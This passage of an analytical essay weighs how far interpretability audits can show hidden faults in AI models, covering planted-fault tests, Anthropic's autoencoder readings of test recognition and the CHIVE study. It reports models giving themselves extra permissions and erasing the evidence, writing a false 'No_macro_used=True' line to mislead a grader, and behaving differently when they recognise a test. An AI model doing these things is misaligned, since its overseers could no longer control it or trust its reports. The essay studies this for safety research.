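If the original weights are (1, 1), the planted ones are (1.5, 0.5) and $q$ is 0.8, the result is (1.4, 0.6). In one model with the age bias, moving the weights back this far left the bias at full strength, and moving them further weakened it. As the weights moved back, the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style recovered towards the original's. They also advise against mixing in general chat data without a special need, because it changed the model's written reasoning in all six of their comparisons.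 Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Each piece of advice removes one artificial feature of planted models, but leaving out the chat data may introduce another.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Suppose a company offers the hospital a tool that finds 90 per cent of planted faults, and it finds nothing in the triage model. How reassuring that is depends on how often the tool would find a fault that had arisen by itself. Let $p$ be the probability, before the inspection, that the model has a serious hidden fault, and $d$ the tool's detection rate for such faults. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

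$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 20 per cent and $d$ at 90 per cent, the probability that a fault remains after a clean inspection is about 2 per cent, and the hospital could reasonably relax. If the detection rate for natural faults is only 16 per cent, which is what oracles achieved on distilled quirks, the inspection lowers the probability only from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent.

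Nobody knows which figure to use. The tool's score reflects how the test models were trained, and the studies above changed such scores several-fold without making the behaviour any rarer. Searches have also found faults that nobody planted, such as OLMo 2's compliance with dangerous requests, which Xiao and Aranguri traced to preference data. But these findings don't give a detection rate, because the number of faults missed is unknown.

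Tests on planted faults can still rule a tool out. If a tool can't find a simple, strong habit, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtle one. Zhong and colleagues make this argument for their yes-or-no rules, though the argument is weaker for the logit lens because their models were damaged.

The hospital could also ask for a test closer to its own case. The supplier would repeat its real fine-tuning on copies of the base model, with the records altered so that short notes are labelled "urgent" more often than they should be. It would vary the strength of the alteration between copies, leave some copies unaltered, and give them all to analysts who don't know which is which. The resulting detection rate would apply to one kind of fault from one supplier's process, which is far more useful to this hospital than a score on cake recipes. It would probably still overstate how often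 analysts would detect a habit picked up in pre-training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours to be harder to detect the earlier they enter, because later training blends them with everything else the model learns, but no one has yet planted a behaviour that early and run the audit.

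## What inspections of released models have shown and how much weight they can bear

Developers who inspect a model before releasing it have no list of planted faults to compare with their findings, so they must check each finding another way. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's inspection of Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial language model, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May 2026. Among other things, they examined whether the model recognised safety tests as tests. If it did, its good behaviour in those tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

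### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its tests

In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the transcript the researchers discuss, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and nothing it wrote suggested that it doubted the story. The researchers then applied natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written descriptions. One description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

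To measure how common such signs were, they examined transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a test, and they counted the transcript if at least one did.

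By this measure, the model showed signs of recognising a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never said so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 16 per cent for a test of whether the model destroys files while coding, and 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate for real conversations on Claude's website was below 1 per cent.

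The 5 per cent threshold is close to the rate found in ordinary work. Two of 50 transcripts (4 per cent) from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool showed signs of test recognition, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. An evaluation with a rate of 6 per cent may therefore be no different from ordinary use, though this is less likely for one with a rate of 26 per cent.

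The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each description has an independent probability $q$ of referring to a test, the share of transcripts that count is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

A $q$ of only 0.6 per cent gives 26 per cent with 50 tokens per transcript, and would give 95 per cent with 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the choice of 50 was arbitrary, and recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations.

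The method can also miss clear cases. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed suspicion of a test less often than the model openly stated it. Even tokens right next to such a statement could have descriptions that didn't mention a test. A transcript whose descriptions show no suspicion is therefore poor evidence that the model believed the scenario was real.

### How Anthropic checked the readings

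Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a scenario for a test. The researchers instead made three changes that ought to move the readings in a predictable direction:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use, and found higher rates in many of the evaluations.
- They steered the model. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. Adding it raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate in all six.
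- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, an exam question in chemistry became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but argues that the checks don't show that this state is a belief. A state that registered artificial wording or a benchmark's layout would respond to the same changes. Some descriptions that counted as signs of recognition fit this objection well. One for a programming problem read "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise that format without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty.

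The three checks also don't show whether recognising a test changed what Opus 4.6 did. There is some evidence of such an effect in other models. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model covertly misbehaved more often when researchers removed signs of test awareness from its written reasoning, and less often when they added them.

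The wording of a single description deserves little trust. According to The Decoder, claims about a text's general topic were correct about 64 per cent of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24 per cent. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but no comparable figure exists for claims about a model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur at several tokens because they found that recurring claims about the text were more often true.

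### A reading that led to training data

In one case from the same inspection, the researchers traced a behavior back to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This supports their explanation, although only retraining without those examples would have tested it directly.

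The tool may not have been needed for this discovery. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a plain description of the fault and asked for five possible causes. One model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. An analyst with that list would still have to decide which cause to investigate, and the tool's descriptions gave Anthropic's researchers a reason to look for mismatched languages.

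Anthropic also tried the tool on the model with a hidden objective from the first large blind audit. Automated investigators without access to the training data found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with natural language autoencoders, and in under 3 per cent with other tools. This is an improvement, but the investigators still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. The result also depended on reading the right layer. Earlier research had shown where this model represented its objective, and explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention it. An analyst with a new model would not know which layer to choose.

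### What system cards claim

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two findings from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations referred to the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

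Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a third example, also from Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader. That is plausible, but someone who read only the code would probably have suspected the same.

Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, point out that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who only read the transcript. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much a white-box tool contributed. They also note that researchers often take readings from the model's internals after it has acted, and a representation of a past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

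Many of the claims also depend on an unstated prediction. One system card reported that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it considered the workaround forbidden. Testing that would require changing the prompt or the activations and observing what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such causal claims should count only as suggestive evidence.

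### Whether outsiders can repeat the work

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Opus 4.6, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements on it. They can still apply the method to other models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. Training a new autoencoder is expensive but feasible. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

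Some of the behaviour was hard to reproduce even when outsiders could try. In one experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They report that this didn't seem to happen through the public service, and that the result depended on small details of how they ran the model.

Some independent evidence about the method comes from a very similar tool that a researcher named Chalnev developed at about the same time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. However, simple probes were better at classifying what the same activations contained.

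Bazzani and Mossing trained their own versions on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and tested them on questions with known answers. In one test, the model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the final question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then had to identify the cause from a description of the activation at the last square.

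The judge's results improved early in the autoencoder's training and then stopped improving, whatever the researchers changed. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. In two other tests, the descriptions became less useful as training went on, even though the reconstructions kept getting closer to the original activations. A short final stage of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it for longer made them vague.

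### Explaining behaviour by editing prompts

Karvonen and colleagues developed a more direct way to check explanations of ordinary behaviour, which they call CHIVE. It has four steps:

1. Sample. They run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. Investigate. An automated investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
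4. Verify. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code that generated random whole numbers by multiplying a random fraction by "max", rounding down and adding "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, the code gives numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two values "a" and "b". The investigator could tell from this change, without looking inside the model, that the misleading names had caused the error.

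The researchers then used these results to test three white-box tools. Language models acting as predictors read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the probability that a predictor rated a randomly chosen edit that had this effect above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

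| Extra information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (transcript only) | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model and for different numbers of consultations.

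The tools changed the predictors' answers, helping on some questions and hurting on others. In one case, a user asked about the goals of video streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". The name appeared elsewhere in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated function, and changing that setting stopped Gemma from filling it in. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly answered that the setting didn't matter.

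The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions the predictor consulted stated the causal link between the two in only three cases.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model could use private knowledge of its own workings to predict its behaviour better than another model could. They trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved a great deal. But in a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two, and both predicted that model's behaviour about equally well. This held whether the data was about Qwen or Llama.

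### Why success on planted faults did not carry over

All three tools had helped investigators in some earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference is that an investigator of a narrowly trained model can look for traces unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself. A tool that lists the prompt's contents doesn't single out that cause.

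The hospital's triage model would present the second kind of problem. For the man with the aching jaw, a tool might report "jaw pain", "nausea", "brief text" and "urgent". The analyst could already see all of this in the note and the label, and would still not know which part of the note mattered. A tool's success at finding planted faults would be a poor guide to how well it could identify that part.

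CHIVE tested too narrow a range of methods and behaviours to show that white-box work is useless. It excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could change the model's activations would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a model that writes code to deceive a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing. CHIVE also covered only behaviours that occurred in at least 30 per cent of responses, so it provides no evidence about rare faults.

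Editing prompts is also cheap, since the study's investigations cost about two dollars each in fees for the investigating model. White-box tools matter most where no clean edit exists, such as when studying whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, but the tools are also hard to check in those cases.

### How much reliability to expect

In his 2025 essay, Amodei argues that people need reliable inspection before they hand important decisions to very powerful systems, and that researchers can achieve it. He compares the goal to a medical scan that would reveal most serious problems in a model, and gives 2027 as Anthropic's target date. His argument that inspection is needed is strong, because observing behaviour alone can't establish what a model would do in situations that nobody can safely test. The evidence that researchers can achieve it is weaker. As of late 2026, they can point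 to faults that the tools helped them find, but they haven't measured how often the tools detect naturally occurring faults. Amodei could fairly reply that the tools are young and have improved quickly.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda writes that he doesn't expect interpretability alone to give high confidence that a model is safe, partly because an inspector who finds nothing can't rule out having missed something. He doesn't expect behavioural tests alone to give that confidence either, so he recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

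The value of this approach depends on whether the layers miss different faults. Suppose a hospital uses three checks, each of which misses 30 per cent of serious faults. If the checks fail independently, 2.7 per cent of faults get past all three, but if they all miss the same faults, 30 per cent do. In CHIVE, the layers overlapped almost completely. The autoencoder's descriptions contained some relevant clues, but adding them to a prediction based on the transcript improved the score by only 0.001. A white-box tool adds little protection if it mostly repeats what a reader can already see. The search for mismatched training data suggests that such tools can do better in some cases.

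Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Amodei also wants scans used alongside other tests. They differ mainly over how much a clean scan could ever prove.

### What a clean track record proves

Some philosophers argue for a third view, that people may trust an instrument that has proved reliable even if nobody can explain each result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, the hospital can trust the triage model without understanding it, provided the model has a long enough record of correct labels.

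The statistics show how much a record can prove. Suppose the model makes serious errors at an unknown rate $p$, and the hospital tests it on $n$ independent cases without finding one. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 3/n$. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is just under 0.1 per cent. A hospital that sees 40,000 patients a year could still have up to about 40 serious errors. To bring the limit down to one in a million, it would need about 3 million clean tests.

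A limit of 0.1 per cent would be excellent for many uses, and no white-box tool can currently offer a comparable limit. But the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose the 3,000 notes came from 30 nurses, and the model either handles all of a nurse's notes well or fails on all of them. The hospital then has only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent.

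A good overall record may also include very few cases of the dangerous kind. If only three of the 3,000 notes were long notes about heart attacks, the record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent on such notes. The hospital could solve this by testing many more of them, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem.

The limit also doesn't apply once the cases change. Suppose 2 per cent of the hospital's patients start coming from a new clinic whose nurses write at length about everyone. If the model fails on half of those patients, its overall error rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the limit, even though the original calculation was correct. The hospital could have recognised this risk by using Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, because they concern how the judgment was learned as well as how often it was right.

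A model that recognises tests might behave differently in use, even if the hospital chose its test cases perfectly. The triage model is unlikely to do this, but the possibility is serious for systems like Opus 4.6. White-box readings can therefore help people who rely on a track record, by giving some evidence of whether the model distinguished the tests from real use.

Developers already argue partly from track records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its current ones are unlikely to have severe and pervasive unnoticed faults. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The first would make the tests less representative, and the second would make earlier models a poor guide to later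 ones.

Such an argument also has to change when new evidence appears. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including one in which Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

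If the hospital found one serious error in its 3,000 tests, the limit would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. An error of a kind the tests had never included would be more worrying, because the hospital would then know its sample had left something out.
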